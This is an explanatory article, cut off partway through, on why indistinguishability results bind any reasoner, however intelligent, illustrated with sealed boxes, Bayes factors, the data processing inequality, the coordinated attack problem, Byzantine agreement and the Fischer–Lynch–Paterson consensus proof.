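# Why indistinguishability results limit every reasoner, however intelligent

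## When are two situations indistinguishable to a reasoner?

An indistinguishability result is a proof that a reasoner would receive the same evidence whichever of two answers to a question was true. Suppose a doctor's only evidence is a blood test, and two diseases both turn it positive. She can't tell from a positive result which disease the patient has, however skilled she is. Such results appear in computer science, statistics, cryptography and philosophy. They are unusual among limits on thinking because their proofs contain no assumption about the reasoner's method or speed.

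In 1956 Edward Moore asked what an experimenter could work out about the inside of a sealed machine by feeding in symbols and reading the symbols that came out. *How Processes Learn*, by Chandy and Misra, builds a theory of what one computer in a network can find out about the others. The theory rests on a single relation, under which two histories of the whole network are the same for a given computer if that computer goes through the same events in both. Database engineers use the idea to make programs easier to check. They let transactions overlap in time, provided that every process gets the results it would have got if the transactions had run one after another, and they can then check their programs against the simpler one-at-a-time case.

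Indistinguishability results depend on exactly what counts as the same evidence. The most careful definitions come from distributed computing, the study of systems of separate computers that each have access to only part of what is going on.

### Runs, local states and policies

A world is one way things might be, including any hidden parts. A run is one complete possible history of a reasoner and the world around it. One world allows many runs because the reasoner's actions and the outcomes of chance events may vary. In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) defines a run as a function that assigns a global state to each moment 0, 1, 2 and so on. A global state is a snapshot of the whole system, with one part for each agent and one for the environment. The environment's part covers whatever the agents' parts leave out, such as messages in transit or a broken link.

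An observation is anything that reaches the reasoner from outside, such as a message or the colour of a lamp. The reasoner's local state is everything it can draw on at a given moment: its initial make-up, its inputs, its memories and the results of any coins it has tossed. Moses's rule of thumb is to include in the local state whatever local information the agent may use in deciding what to do. In *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, Halpern (2018) gives the example of a poker player, whose local state might consist of the cards in her hand, the bets the others have made, any other cards she has seen and whatever she knows about her opponents' strategies.

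A modeller has to decide how much to put into the local state. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, start from an agent's full history: its initial state and the messages it has sent and received, in order, with clock readings if it has a clock and coin tosses if it tosses coins. The information available to the agent, which they call its "view", can contain less than this history but not more. Halpern's forgetful poker player, who no longer remembers all the bets, has less in his local state than an attentive player would after the same game. The opposite mistake is to leave out something the reasoner does have. If a modeller forgets the clock, two situations may be indistinguishable in the model although the reasoner can easily tell them apart.

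A policy is a rule that assigns each local state an action, an answer or a probability distribution over actions or answers. Computer scientists usually call it a protocol, and game theorists call it a strategy. The rule doesn't have to be one that a computer could carry out. An infinite table listing the ideal response to every possible local state is also a policy, so the term covers reasoners far beyond any real machine.

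Two runs are indistinguishable to a reasoner, at a given moment in each, if its local state is the same at both moments. The two moments can fall at different times, since a reasoner without a clock may be unable to tell the third hour of one run from the fifth hour of another. The reasoner doesn't need to have a mind. Moses argues that a designer can ascribe knowledge to a ten-line program from outside, going only by the information available to it, though he acknowledges that it seems odd to ask what such a program considers possible.

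Whether a reasoner can tell two situations apart also depends on which runs are possible. An example from Moses illustrates this. Four agents stand in a line, and each holds a number. Agent 1 has to print the largest of the four numbers and nothing else. It holds 75 and receives a message that Agent 2 holds 100. In one run, 100 is the largest number. In another, Agent 1 receives the same message, but Agent 3 holds 150. Agent 1's local state is the same in both runs, so it can't yet tell whether printing 100 would be right.

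Under different rules, Agent 4 begins by sending its number to Agent 3, and each agent passes along the larger of its own number and the one it has just received. The message "100" is now conclusive, because there is no longer any run in which Agent 3 holds 150 and Agent 2 sends 100. The message is the same, but the set of runs that could have produced it has changed. Silence can also rule out runs. Moses considers a version in which all agents start together, every message takes one tick of the clock, and agents forward a number only if it is larger than any they have sent before. If Agent 1 has a clock and knows that nobody is more than three links away, it can conclude at time 3, having heard nothing more, that no larger number is on its way.

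### Three sealed boxes

A smaller example is enough to make the general argument. A sealed box has ten buttons, numbered 1 to 10, and one lamp, which lights green or red at each press. There are three possible worlds, each with a different box. In box A, every button gives green. In box B, every button gives green except button 7, which gives red. Box C behaves as A does but has a different part inside, which never affects the lamp. The reasoner starts out the same in all three worlds. The lamp is its only source of information about the box, so it can't weigh the box, listen to it or open it.

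The reasoner presses buttons 1 to 6 in order. Write $O_n(w)$ for the list of colours that it receives in world $w$ when it presses buttons 1 to $n$. This $O_n$ is an observation function: it takes a world and returns what the reasoner gets to see there. For the first six presses,

$$O_6(A) = O_6(B) = O_6(C) = (\text{green, green, green, green, green, green}).$$

The reasoner started in the same state in all three worlds, has seen the same thing in each, and has made no random choices, so its local state is the same in all three.

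The six presses rule out some boxes, such as those in which button 3 gives red. Button 3 gives green in every box that remains, so the reasoner knows that it gives green. This follows Halpern and Moses's definition of knowledge, in which an agent knows a fact at some point in a run if the fact holds at every point that the agent can't distinguish from that one. By this definition the reasoner doesn't know whether button 7 gives red or whether the odd part is inside.

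The reasoner could find out about button 7 by pressing it. After that press, $O_7(A) = O_7(C)$, with seven greens, while $O_7(B)$ ends in red. But pressing buttons cannot reveal the odd part. No series of presses, in any order and with any number of repeats, separates A from C, because the two boxes return the same colour for every button.

Pressing button 7 would rule out possibilities only through the lamp's response. Chandy and Misra describe a general version of this for networks of computers. The set of histories that a process can't tell apart may shrink when the process receives a message, but can't shrink when it sends one. An internal event, which involves no communication with anything outside the process, doesn't change the set's size. Another hour spent thinking about the six greens is an internal event for the reasoner.

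### Four grades of sameness

People use the word "indistinguishable" for at least four relations, and a limit that holds under one of them can fail under another. The strictest is the one already defined, having the same local state. Two particular runs are indistinguishable in this sense only if everything the reasoner has to go on is the same in both, as it is for the runs with boxes A, B and C after six presses.

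When chance is involved, that relation misses some cases in which the evidence doesn't help. Suppose that the lamps in A and C have a fault, so that each press of any button has a one in ten chance of showing red, independently of every other press. A reasoner with box A might see six greens, while a reasoner with box C might see a red only at the third of six presses. Their local states differ, but the difference doesn't help either of them work out which box it has, since six greens in a row come up about 53 times in 100 with either box, and a single red at the third press comes up about 6 times in 100 with either box. The same is true of every other list of colours, so $P_A(x) = P_C(x)$ for every list $x$, where $P_w(x)$ is the probability of receiving $x$ in world $w$. This comparison is between the probabilities of observations in two worlds, rather than between the observations in two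 single runs.

Statisticians and econometricians call indistinguishable situations observationally equivalent. In an encyclopaedia entry on identification, Dufour and Hsiao (2006) apply the term to structures (full specifications of how the data arise) that give the observations the same distribution. They call a quantity identifiable if it has the same value in any two observationally equivalent structures. A reasoner can therefore learn some things about a world without being able to tell exactly which world it is. Suppose a baker weighs many loaves, once each, on an unreliable scale, and the true weights and the scale's errors follow independent bell curves. The variance of the readings is then the variance of the true weights plus the variance of the errors. If the readings have a variance of 4, the loaves may account for 1 and the scale for 3, or each may account for 2. With the same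 average weight and no bias in the scale, both cases give exactly the same distribution of readings. By weighing more loaves, the baker can estimate the total variance as precisely as she likes, but she can never learn from the readings alone how much of it comes from the scale.

Two worlds may also give nearly the same probabilities. The usual measure is the total variation distance, which cryptographers tend to call statistical distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any one observable event. Barak (2005), in lecture notes on cryptography, writes it as a maximum over all sets $S$ of possible observations:

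$$\Delta(X, Y) = \max_S \big| \Pr[X \in S] - \Pr[Y \in S] \big|.$$

A distance of 0 means that the probabilities are the same, and a distance of 1 means that a single observation is enough to tell the worlds apart. Suppose one faulty box shows red on 10 per cent of presses and another on 11 per cent. The distance between them for a single press is 0.01, so one press gives almost no evidence about which box it is. After 10,000 presses, however, the boxes will show about 1,000 and 1,100 reds, and chance will typically move each count by only about 30. A reasoner who chooses the first box when the count is below 1,050 and the second when it is above will be right about 95 times in 100.

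Two situations that are nearly the same to a reasoner, unlike two that are exactly the same, can become easier to tell apart with more observations. If a reasoner can't tell X from Y at all, and can't tell Y from Z at all, then it can't tell X from Z. This doesn't hold when the situations are only nearly the same. In a row of boxes that show red on 10, 11, 12 per cent of presses and so on, each box is nearly the same as its neighbour, but the boxes at the two ends may show red at very different rates.

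In the remaining case, the observations differ between the worlds, perhaps enormously, but no feasible computation can exploit the difference. For example, one box has a lamp that follows a fair coin, and another has a lamp that follows a program that stretches a secret key of 128 binary digits into a long list of reds and greens. The reasoner knows the program but not the key, and it records 256 presses. The coin can produce any of $2^{256}$ lists, while the program can produce at most $2^{128}$, one for each key. A list from the program always matches some key, but a list from the coin does so with a probability of at most $2^{-128}$. Checking whether any key gives the recorded list therefore separates the two boxes almost perfectly, so the total variation distance between them is very close to 1. However, the obvious way to check is to try the keys one by one, which may mean trying all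 of the roughly $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ keys.

Cryptographers build on this situation by assuming that some such programs leave no shortcut past the search, though nobody has proved this. *Computational Indistinguishability* (2010), a set of lecture slides from a university cryptology course, warns that the best statistical test is often infeasible, because it compares how probable the data would be under each hypothesis and those probabilities can be too hard to compute. The slides therefore include a time limit in their definition. Two distributions are $(t, \varepsilon)$-indistinguishable if no algorithm that runs within time $t$ can tell them apart with an advantage of more than $\varepsilon$, where the advantage is the gap between how often the algorithm gives a particular verdict on data from one distribution and how often it gives that verdict on data from the other. Barak limits the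 size of a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates, instead of the running time. Both definitions take the reasoner's resources into account, whereas the same local state, $P_A(x) = P_C(x)$ and the total variation distance are all defined without reference to them.

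## Why does more intelligence not help when the observations are the same?

A reasoner's speed and skill don't affect whether two worlds leave it in the same local state. When two worlds do, its policy gives the same output in both, however intelligent it is, because a policy is a function and a function gives one output for each input.

Suppose the reasoner has seen six greens and must say which colour button 7 gives. The right answer is "green" for box A and "red" for box B. Let $s(w)$ be the reasoner's local state in world $w$, and let $f$ be its policy. Since $s(A) = s(B)$, it follows that $f(s(A)) = f(s(B))$. The reasoner gives the same answer about both boxes, so it is wrong about one of them. Goren and Moses (2018), in *Silence*, use this step to analyse networks in which computers pass on information by not sending messages. They point out that a computer following a deterministic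 protocol must act the same way in any two runs it can't tell apart.

A cleverer reasoner would have a different policy and might say "red" where a simpler one says "green". But it would say "red" about both boxes, so it would be wrong about box A instead of box B. The argument works for every $f$, so no policy is right about both boxes.

### Coins and longer thought

A reasoner can also make random choices. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) studies what such a reasoner should believe when it acts. If its local state is the same in two situations, it takes each action with the same probability in both. Suppose the reasoner rolls a die, says "green" on 1 to 4 and says "red" on 5 or 6. It says "green" with probability 2/3 whether it has box A or box B. If two copies of the reasoner face one box each and roll separately, both are right with probability 2/9, and both are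 wrong with the same probability.

The die must behave the same way in both worlds. If a magnet in box B made sixes more likely, rolling the die would be a way of observing the box.

Thinking for longer doesn't help the reasoner tell the two worlds apart. A thinking step is anything that changes its local state without new input, such as doing a sum, recalling a fact or trying out a hypothesis. Let $T$ be the rule that turns the local state before a step into the local state after it, so that $s_{t+1} = T(s_t)$. The reasoner starts in the same state in both worlds, so $s_0(A) = s_0(B)$. If its states are equal after $t$ steps, they are equal after $t+1$ steps, because $T$ is a function. By induction, they are equal after any number of steps. If some steps involve coin tosses, the same induction shows that each possible state has the same probability in both worlds. The decision to stop thinking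 also depends only on the local state, so when the reasoner stops carries no information about which world it is in.

The induction also covers a reasoner that improves itself. Its program is part of its local state from the start, so rewriting that program is another thinking step. If the reasoner spends a year making itself far more intelligent, it becomes the same reasoner in both worlds, with the same six green observations.

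The proof doesn't require $f$ or $T$ to be something a computer could carry out. A reasoner might be able to tell in one thinking step whether any given program will ever stop running, which Alan Turing proved no computer program can do in every case. It would still give the same answer about both boxes. *Computability in Distributed Computing* (Herlihy, Rajsbaum and Raynal, 2012) makes the equivalent point about networks of computers that can crash or run slowly. The limits on what such a network can do would be the same even if each computer could compute functions beyond any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The paper traces these limits to ambiguity. A computer that has heard nothing from another can't tell whether the other has crashed or is just slow, and extra computing power doesn't help.

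### The chance of being right

The function argument puts a number on how well any reasoner can do. Suppose that it must answer either "green" or "red", and that it says "green" with probability $p$. The probability is the same in both worlds, so its chance of being right is $p$ with box A and $1-p$ with box B. The two chances always add up to 1, and the smaller of them can't be more than one half:

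$$\min(p,\, 1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A reasoner that is right 99 times in 100 with box A is right only once in 100 with box B. No reasoner, however intelligent, can guarantee being right more than half the time whichever box it is given, and anyone can guarantee exactly half by tossing a fair coin.

The bound gets tighter as the number of possible answers grows. Suppose that exactly one of the buttons 7 to 10 gives red and the reasoner has to name it. The probabilities with which it names each of the four buttons add up to 1, so at least one of them is no more than a quarter. If that button is the red one, the reasoner has at most a one in four chance of being right. It could answer "I don't know" to avoid being wrong, but each time it would also give up the chance of being right.

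A reasoner may have grounds for thinking that one world is more likely than the other. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows what happens to such a belief after an observation $x$:

$$\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P_A(x)}{P_B(x)}.$$

The last fraction, the Bayes factor, compares how probable the observation was in each world. Six greens were certain with either box, so the factor is 1. A reasoner whose prior for box A was 0.9 began with odds of 9 to 1 and still has those odds after the six presses. Another reasoner that began at 0.2 stays at 0.2. The result is the same with faulty lamps, provided both boxes have the same fault.

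Zamir and Moses give an example in which a Bayes factor of 1 leaves an agent almost certain. Alice wants to act at the same moment as Bob, but each message between them has a one in ten chance of getting lost. She sends him two messages, and he will act if at least one arrives, which has a probability of 0.99. He then replies "Yes" if he is going to act and "No" if he isn't. If no reply reaches Alice, she knows it got lost, but a "Yes" was as likely to get lost as a "No". The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and her belief that Bob will act stays at 0.99. Her confidence comes entirely from what she knew about the link before she waited for a reply.

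The prior also affects how often a reasoner can expect to be right. If box A turns up nine times in ten, a reasoner that always says "green" is right nine times in ten, and no policy based on the six greens does better on average. But that reasoner is wrong every time it gets box B. It also can't use the six greens to tell whether it had good reason to start from 0.9.

### Processing the evidence

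Information theory has a more general version of the argument, which also applies when the observations differ between the worlds. It uses mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, which is how much learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$ on average. Mutual information is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin.

Let $\theta$ be the world, $x$ the observations and $y$ anything that a reasoner produces from the observations, such as a summary, a calculation or a verdict. The data processing inequality states that

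$$I(\theta; x) \ge I(\theta; y).$$

The reasoner's output can't contain more information about the world than its observations did. A short proof appears in *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017). It splits the information that $x$ and $y$ jointly carry about the world in two ways:

$$I(\theta; x, y) = I(\theta; x) + I(\theta; y \mid x) = I(\theta; y) + I(\theta; x \mid y).$$

The term $I(\theta; y \mid x)$ is the information $y$ adds about the world once $x is known. It is zero because the reasoner produced $y$ from $x$, perhaps with coin tosses unrelated to the world, and nothing else. The term $I(\theta; x \mid y)$ is the information $x$ adds once $y$ is known, and it can't be negative. So $I(\theta; x)$ is at least as large as $I(\theta; y)$, and the two are equal only if $y$ keeps all the information in $x$ about the world.

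For example, suppose a box is equally likely to be type 0 or type 1, and a lamp's colour indicates the type correctly nine times in ten. The type is one bit of information, and the lamp provides about 0.53 bits of it. A clerk then copies down the colour but makes a mistake one time in ten. Someone who sees only the copy can name the type correctly 82 times in 100, and the copy carries about 0.32 bits about the type. A more careful clerk would preserve more of the 0.53 bits, but no clerk, however brilliant, could add to them. With boxes A and B, the six greens carry zero bits about which box is there, so anything a reasoner derives from them also carries zero bits.

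In lecture slides on information theory, Xie summarizes the data processing inequality as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". This is exactly true of an ideal reasoner, which already gets everything out of its data, but processing can help real reasoners a great deal because they don't. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, notes that processing can make a calculation feasible or reduce the effect of noise, though it can't replace missing data. Engineers often clean up an image before passing it to a program that classifies it. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, investigates when this is worthwhile, given that the best possible classifier would gain nothing from it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Kolter and Wilson (2026) define a measure of information for observers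 with limited computing power, under which computation can create information that such an observer can use. All of these gains bring a limited reasoner closer to the ideal one, which is still bound by the inequality.

The same cap applies to a group whose members share the same evidence. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that a large group can be nearly infallible even if its members aren't, as long as their votes are independent. If each juror is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 jurors is right about 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that real juries rarely meet the independence condition. Condorcet's model requires each vote to depend directly on whether the defendant is guilty, but in a courtroom the votes depend on guilt only through the evidence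 the jurors share.

Suppose a panel of judges reads the transcript of a trial. The transcript points to the wrong verdict in one trial out of ten. Each judge has an independent 80 per cent chance of reading it correctly and voting the way it points. A judge alone is right 74 per cent of the time, because $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. The majority of a very large panel almost always reads the transcript correctly, so the panel is right about 90 per cent of the time. Adding more judges can't take it past 90 per cent, because the transcript is misleading in the remaining trials.

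If the transcript would have been the same whether the defendant was guilty or innocent, the panel has no advantage over a single judge. Each judge is equally likely to vote for conviction either way, so the majority is equally likely to convict. If the panel convicts with probability $q$, it is right with probability $q$ when the defendant is guilty and $1-q$ when the defendant is innocent. The same limit applies to an appeal court that reads only the transcript and the panel's opinions, and to a chain of AI systems that grade one another's verdicts on a single record.

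### Knowing before acting

Moses extends the argument from answering questions to taking actions with what he calls the knowledge of preconditions principle. If an action is permissible only when some condition holds, then an agent that never breaks this rule can take the action only when it knows the condition holds.

His example is a bank whose cash machines may pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. A machine loses contact with the bank, and Alice, who has plenty of money, tries to make a withdrawal. The machine can't check her balance, so there is another possible run in which its local state is the same but her account is empty. If it pays her in the first run, it also pays her in the second and breaks the bank's rule. It therefore has to refuse Alice, even though paying her would have done no harm. The rule is only about the money in the account, but a machine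 can follow it reliably only if it has information showing that the account holds enough.

Moses proves the principle in the same way for any action and any condition. If a fact $\varphi$ holds at every point where agent $i$ performs an action, then $K_i\varphi$ (agent $i$ knows $\varphi$) also holds at every such point. The proof requires only that the agent's local state determines whether it performs the action. Moses calls such an action "conscious", although the agent can be as simple as a cash machine.

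The principle shows how demanding some ordinary rules are. Moses applies it to a legal system that must never jail anyone for a crime they didn't commit. Before convicting a defendant, the judge would have to know that the defendant was guilty, meaning that no innocent person could ever face the same evidence. If an innocent person could, the judge would convict them too.

Goren and Moses apply the principle to databases. Several computers vote on whether to go ahead with a transaction, and a computer may commit to it only if every vote was "yes". A computer that commits must therefore know how all the others voted, but it doesn't need a message from each of them. Suppose that at most two computers can crash, and that three computers would each have sent a warning if anyone had voted "no". If all three are silent, at least one of them is still working and would have sent a warning, so every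 vote was "yes". A designer can use the principle to work out what information a computer needs before it acts, and then look for the most efficient way to provide it.

According to Moses, a designer must get the necessary information to the agent and ensure that the agent detects when it knows enough to act. Intelligence can help with detection, because an agent may have all the evidence it needs and fail to see what follows from it. But Moses defines an agent's knowledge as everything that an ideal reasoner could conclude from the agent's local state, whether or not the agent can draw those conclusions itself. He says that even a light switch in the "off" position can count as knowing that the lamp is unlit. An agent that doesn't know something in this sense can't work it out by thinking harder.

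The principle applies to rules that must hold in every run, and it fails if the agent only has to succeed most of the time. In Zamir and Moses's example, Alice has to make sure that Bob acts with her at least 95 per cent of the time. She can do this by sending her two messages and then acting whatever happens, since Bob will act with probability 0.99. In 9 runs out of 1,000, both messages get lost and Bob's "No" gets through, so Alice acts although she is certain that Bob won't. She still meets the target because these runs are so rare.

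They prove that a weaker principle holds in such cases. An agent's average degree of belief in the condition when it acts is equal to the probability that the condition holds when it acts. Alice receives a "Yes" with probability 0.891 and is then certain that Bob will act. She receives nothing with probability 0.1, and her belief is then 0.99. She receives a "No" with probability 0.009, and her belief is then 0. Her average belief is

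$$0.891 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.009 \times 0 = 0.99,$$

which is the probability that Bob acts.

The theorem requires the agent's random choice of action to be independent of the condition, given the agent's local state. To see why, suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to press a button, and the condition is "I am not pressing the button". Before the toss, the agent gives this condition a probability of one half, but the condition is false whenever the agent presses the button.

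Zamir and Moses also show that an agent with a very high success rate must usually be confident when it acts. If it succeeds with probability $1-\varepsilon^2$, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ it is at least $1-\varepsilon$ confident of success when it acts. For example, an agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time must be at least 90 per cent confident at least 90 per cent of the times it acts. If its observations are the same in the worlds where it would succeed and the worlds where it would fail, then by Bayes' rule its confidence stays at the prior, and its success rate also equals the prior.

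### The premises

If any of the argument's three premises is false, the proof no longer applies, and a reasoner may be able to do better than the bound of one half.

1. The observations are fixed and match. The reasoner starts in the same state in both worlds, and both worlds give it the same observations, or give every possible series of observations the same probability. If the reasoner's actions affect what it observes, the worlds have to match under the actions that it actually takes. Boxes A and B match for a reasoner that presses only buttons 1 to 6, but not for one that presses button 7.

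2. Nothing leaks from the world into the reasoning except through those observations. In the notation of the data processing inequality, $p(y \mid x, \theta) = p(y \mid x)$, so that once the observations are given, the world makes no further difference to what the reasoner produces. Suppose that the odd part in box C draws power from the reasoner's own supply and slows it down. A reasoner with a clock could then tell box C from box A by timing its own thoughts, although the lamp behaves in the same way with both.

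3. The reasoner has to succeed in both worlds. This means that both worlds are possible, that no single answer is right in both, and that being right in one doesn't make up for being wrong in the other. The question of what colour button 3 gives doesn't meet this premise, because "green" is right for both boxes. Nor does a task in which the reasoner only has to be right on average, where it can score 90 per cent on button 7 by always saying "green" if nine boxes in ten are of type A.

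## Which proven impossibility results rest on this argument?

This argument is a standard method of proof in distributed computing. Lynch (1989) counted more than 100 such proofs in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* and found that they all rely on the idea that a computer that receives the same information in two runs behaves the same way in both.

One of the earliest examples concerns two computers that share a resource, such as a printer, and must never use it at the same time. They communicate only through one memory cell, and each must eventually get its turn. Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard proved that a cell with two possible values isn't enough. Three values are enough, but with two, the cell must hold the same value in two situations that call for different behaviour. For example, the second computer may be printing in one situation and not need the printer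 in the other. If the first computer's own state is also the same in both, it either goes ahead in both and spoils a print job, or waits in both and never gets to use a free printer.

That proof compares two runs, as the argument about button 7 did. Other proofs need a chain of runs in which each run looks the same as the next to at least one party.

### Two generals and a messenger

Halpern and Moses use the coordinated attack problem, which Gray introduced in 1978, to study what coordination requires. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. The divisions will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or be captured. They have no plan at the start, and neither will attack if no message gets through.

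Suppose General A sends the order "Attack at dawn" and it arrives. A doesn't know that it has arrived, so B sends a reply. Now B doesn't know whether the reply has arrived, so A has to confirm it, and B then has to acknowledge the confirmation. The exchange never reaches a point where both generals can safely stop. This rules out only one kind of protocol, but there is also a proof that rules out every protocol in which the generals follow deterministic policies. (A later section covers generals who toss coins.)

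Suppose a protocol works and has both generals attack after an order, a reply and a confirmation have arrived. In a second run, the confirmation is lost and no later message arrives. A sends the confirmation in both runs and hears nothing afterwards, so A's local state is the same and A attacks in both. The protocol never lets a general attack alone, so B must also attack in both. Repeating this step removes the reply, and then the order.

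| Messages that arrive | Who can't tell this run from the one above | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Order, reply, confirmation | | Both attack |
| Order, reply | A, who sent the confirmation | A attacks, so B must too |
| Order | B, who sent the reply | B attacks, so A must too |
| None | A, who sent the order | A attacks, so B must too |

In the last run, both generals attack although no message has arrived, which contradicts the assumption that they stay put without communication. If the protocol used 1,000 messages, the table would have 1,001 rows and end in the same contradiction. So the only correct protocols are those in which neither general ever attacks.

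Both generals can tell the top run from the bottom one, because each receives at least one message in the top run and none in the bottom one. The chain can still connect the two runs because the general who cannot tell adjacent runs apart alternates from one step to the next.

Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of common knowledge. A fact $\varphi$ is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If $E\varphi$ means "everyone knows $\varphi$" and $E^k\varphi$ repeats "everyone knows that" $k$ times, then common knowledge is

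$$C\varphi = E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

Halpern and Moses prove that when the generals attack under a correct protocol, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. This means that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. In any run that A can't tell from the actual one, A attacks, and so B does too because the protocol is correct. A therefore knows that both are attacking, and B knows it for the same reason. Since this holds whenever both attack, repeating the step gives every level of knowledge. But each message adds at most one level, so no finite number of messages provides them all. For example, B learns the plan from the order, and A learns from the reply that B knows the plan.

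The generals need every level of knowledge, but for some tasks a finite number of levels is enough. In a well-known puzzle, $k$ children have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except their own. Their father repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that they are muddy. The muddy children can eventually do so if the group has $k$ levels of knowledge that at least one child is muddy, but not if it has only $k-1$.

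An engineer can get around the result only by changing which runs are possible. Guaranteeing that every message eventually arrives isn't enough. Halpern and Moses prove that the same limit holds when delivery can take any length of time, because the sender still can't tell whether the last message has arrived.

Even when there is a limit on how long messages can take, an order may never become common knowledge. Suppose that every message arrives either at once or after exactly an hour, and that A sends B an undated order at midnight. At one o'clock A can be sure that B has the order. But B doesn't know when A sent it, so B can't be sure that A knows it has arrived until an hour after receiving it. Each further round of "A knows that B knows" takes another hour, so the order never becomes common knowledge.

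If the generals share a clock and A writes the time on the order, the order becomes common knowledge at one o'clock. A no longer has to allow for a run in which B still lacks the order at that time, because no such run is possible. The same is true if every message takes exactly an hour. Real clocks and networks are never this exact, and Halpern and Moses prove that even a tiny uncertainty about timing can prevent any new fact from becoming common knowledge. However, real systems can often guarantee that all parties act within a short time of one another, which requires only a weaker form of common knowledge.

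The engineer could instead accept a small risk of failure, as Alice did in the earlier example with Bob. But with an unreliable messenger, no protocol that ever leads the generals to attack can guarantee even that if one attacks, the other eventually will.

### Three parties, one of whom may lie

Reliable messages and good clocks don't solve the problem if one of the parties may lie. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each start with a 0 or a 1. Each pair has its own link, and every message arrives on time. One of the three may be faulty and send anything. The honest parties must decide on the same number, and if they all started with the same number, they must decide on that one.

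If Carol tells Alice "0" and Bob tells Alice that Carol told him "1", then either Bob or Carol is lying, but Alice can't tell which. To prove that no protocol can overcome this difficulty, Lynch favours an argument that she published with Michael Fischer and Michael Merritt in 1986. It begins by supposing that three programs, one for each party, solve the problem. Make two copies of each program, start one copy with 0 and the other with 1, and join the six copies in a ring:

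Alice 0 – Bob 0 – Carol 0 – Alice 1 – Bob 1 – Carol 1 – back to Alice 0.

Each copy is linked to one copy of each of the other two parties, as in the original three-party network. A copy of Alice has links to a copy of Bob and a copy of Carol, and nothing that arrives on those links reveals that there are six copies instead of three. The original problem has no rules for a ring of six, but its rules for two honest parties still apply, because each pair of neighbours in the ring could be the honest pair in a three-party run.

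Alice 0 and Bob 0 see exactly what they would see in a run where Alice and Bob are honest, both start with 0, and Carol is lying. In that run, Carol sends Alice whatever Carol 1 sends to Alice 0 in the ring, and sends Bob whatever Carol 0 sends to Bob 0. She can work out these messages by running the other four copies herself, so she doesn't need to be cleverer than Alice or Bob. The honest parties must decide on 0 because both started with 0, so Alice 0 and Bob 0 must also decide on 0 in the ring. Two other pairs of neighbours give similar conditions.

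| Neighbours in the ring | Three-party run that looks the same to them | What they must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Alice 0 and Bob 0 | Both start with 0, and Carol lies | Both decide on 0 |
| Bob 1 and Carol 1 | Both start with 1, and Alice lies | Both decide on 1 |
| Carol 1 and Alice 0 | Carol starts with 1, Alice starts with 0, and Bob lies | Both decide on the same number |

Alice 0 must decide on 0 and Carol 1 must decide on 1, but they must also agree. So no three programs can meet all these conditions, however much computing power the parties have.

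The ring argument also limits programs that toss coins. Each time the ring runs, at least one of the three conditions in the table fails, so their probabilities of failure add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities is 1/3 or more. So in at least one of the three-party runs, the parties succeed with probability at most 2/3. Lynch credits this bound to Karlin and Yao.

A group of $3t$ parties can't reach agreement if $t$ of them may lie. Agreement therefore requires at least four parties if one may lie, and at least seven if two may lie.

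Lynch uses a longer ring to show that three parties can't keep their clocks together if one of them may be faulty. Copies at the top of the ring have slow clocks and copies at the bottom have fast ones, with only a tiny difference in speed between neighbours. Each pair of neighbours could be the honest pair in a three-party run, so they must adjust their clocks to stay close to each other. If every pair does this, either some slow copies must set their clocks far ahead or some fast copies must set theirs far back. Those copies then break another rule, which requires honest parties to keep their adjusted clocks roughly within the range of their physical clocks.

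Digital signatures get around the limit on agreement. A signature is a string of digits that anyone can check but only the signer can produce. In the run that Alice 0 and Bob 0 seem to be in, Carol has to make up messages from a Bob who started with 1. She can't do this if the messages must carry Bob's signature. The run then no longer looks the same as the ring, so the premise that the observations match is false.

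The three parties can now reach agreement in two rounds. In the first, each party signs its number and sends it to the other two. In the second, each passes on the signed numbers it received and ignores any new number that comes directly from its signer. If Carol sent Alice a signed 0 and Bob a signed 1, both of them will hold both messages and can see that she lied. They count her number as 0, as they also do if she sent nothing, and go with the majority of the three numbers.

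This solution works only if the liar's computing power is limited. A liar with unlimited power could try every possible string until one passed the check for Bob's signature, which would make agreement impossible again. Signatures therefore rest on the same kind of unproved assumption as the lamp with the secret key, that no method is much faster than trying every possibility.

### A crashed computer or a slow one

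In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that a group of computers may fail to reach agreement even when no message is false or lost. Each computer starts with a 0 or a 1. Every message arrives eventually, but it may take any length of time. The computers may run at any speed, have no shared clock and follow deterministic policies. At most one may crash, stopping for good without warning. No two computers may decide on different numbers, and both numbers must be possible outcomes. Under these conditions, every protocol has a possible run in which no computer ever decides.

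When a computer falls silent, the others can't tell whether it has crashed or is only slow. If they wait and it has crashed, they will wait for ever. If they decide without it and it is only slow, it may already have decided on the other number. This isn't yet a proof, because a well-designed protocol might never depend so heavily on one computer.

To complete the argument, Fischer and colleagues consider the state of the whole system, including messages not yet delivered. They call a state bivalent if it can still lead to either decision, 0-valent if it can lead only to 0, and 1-valent if it can lead only to 1.

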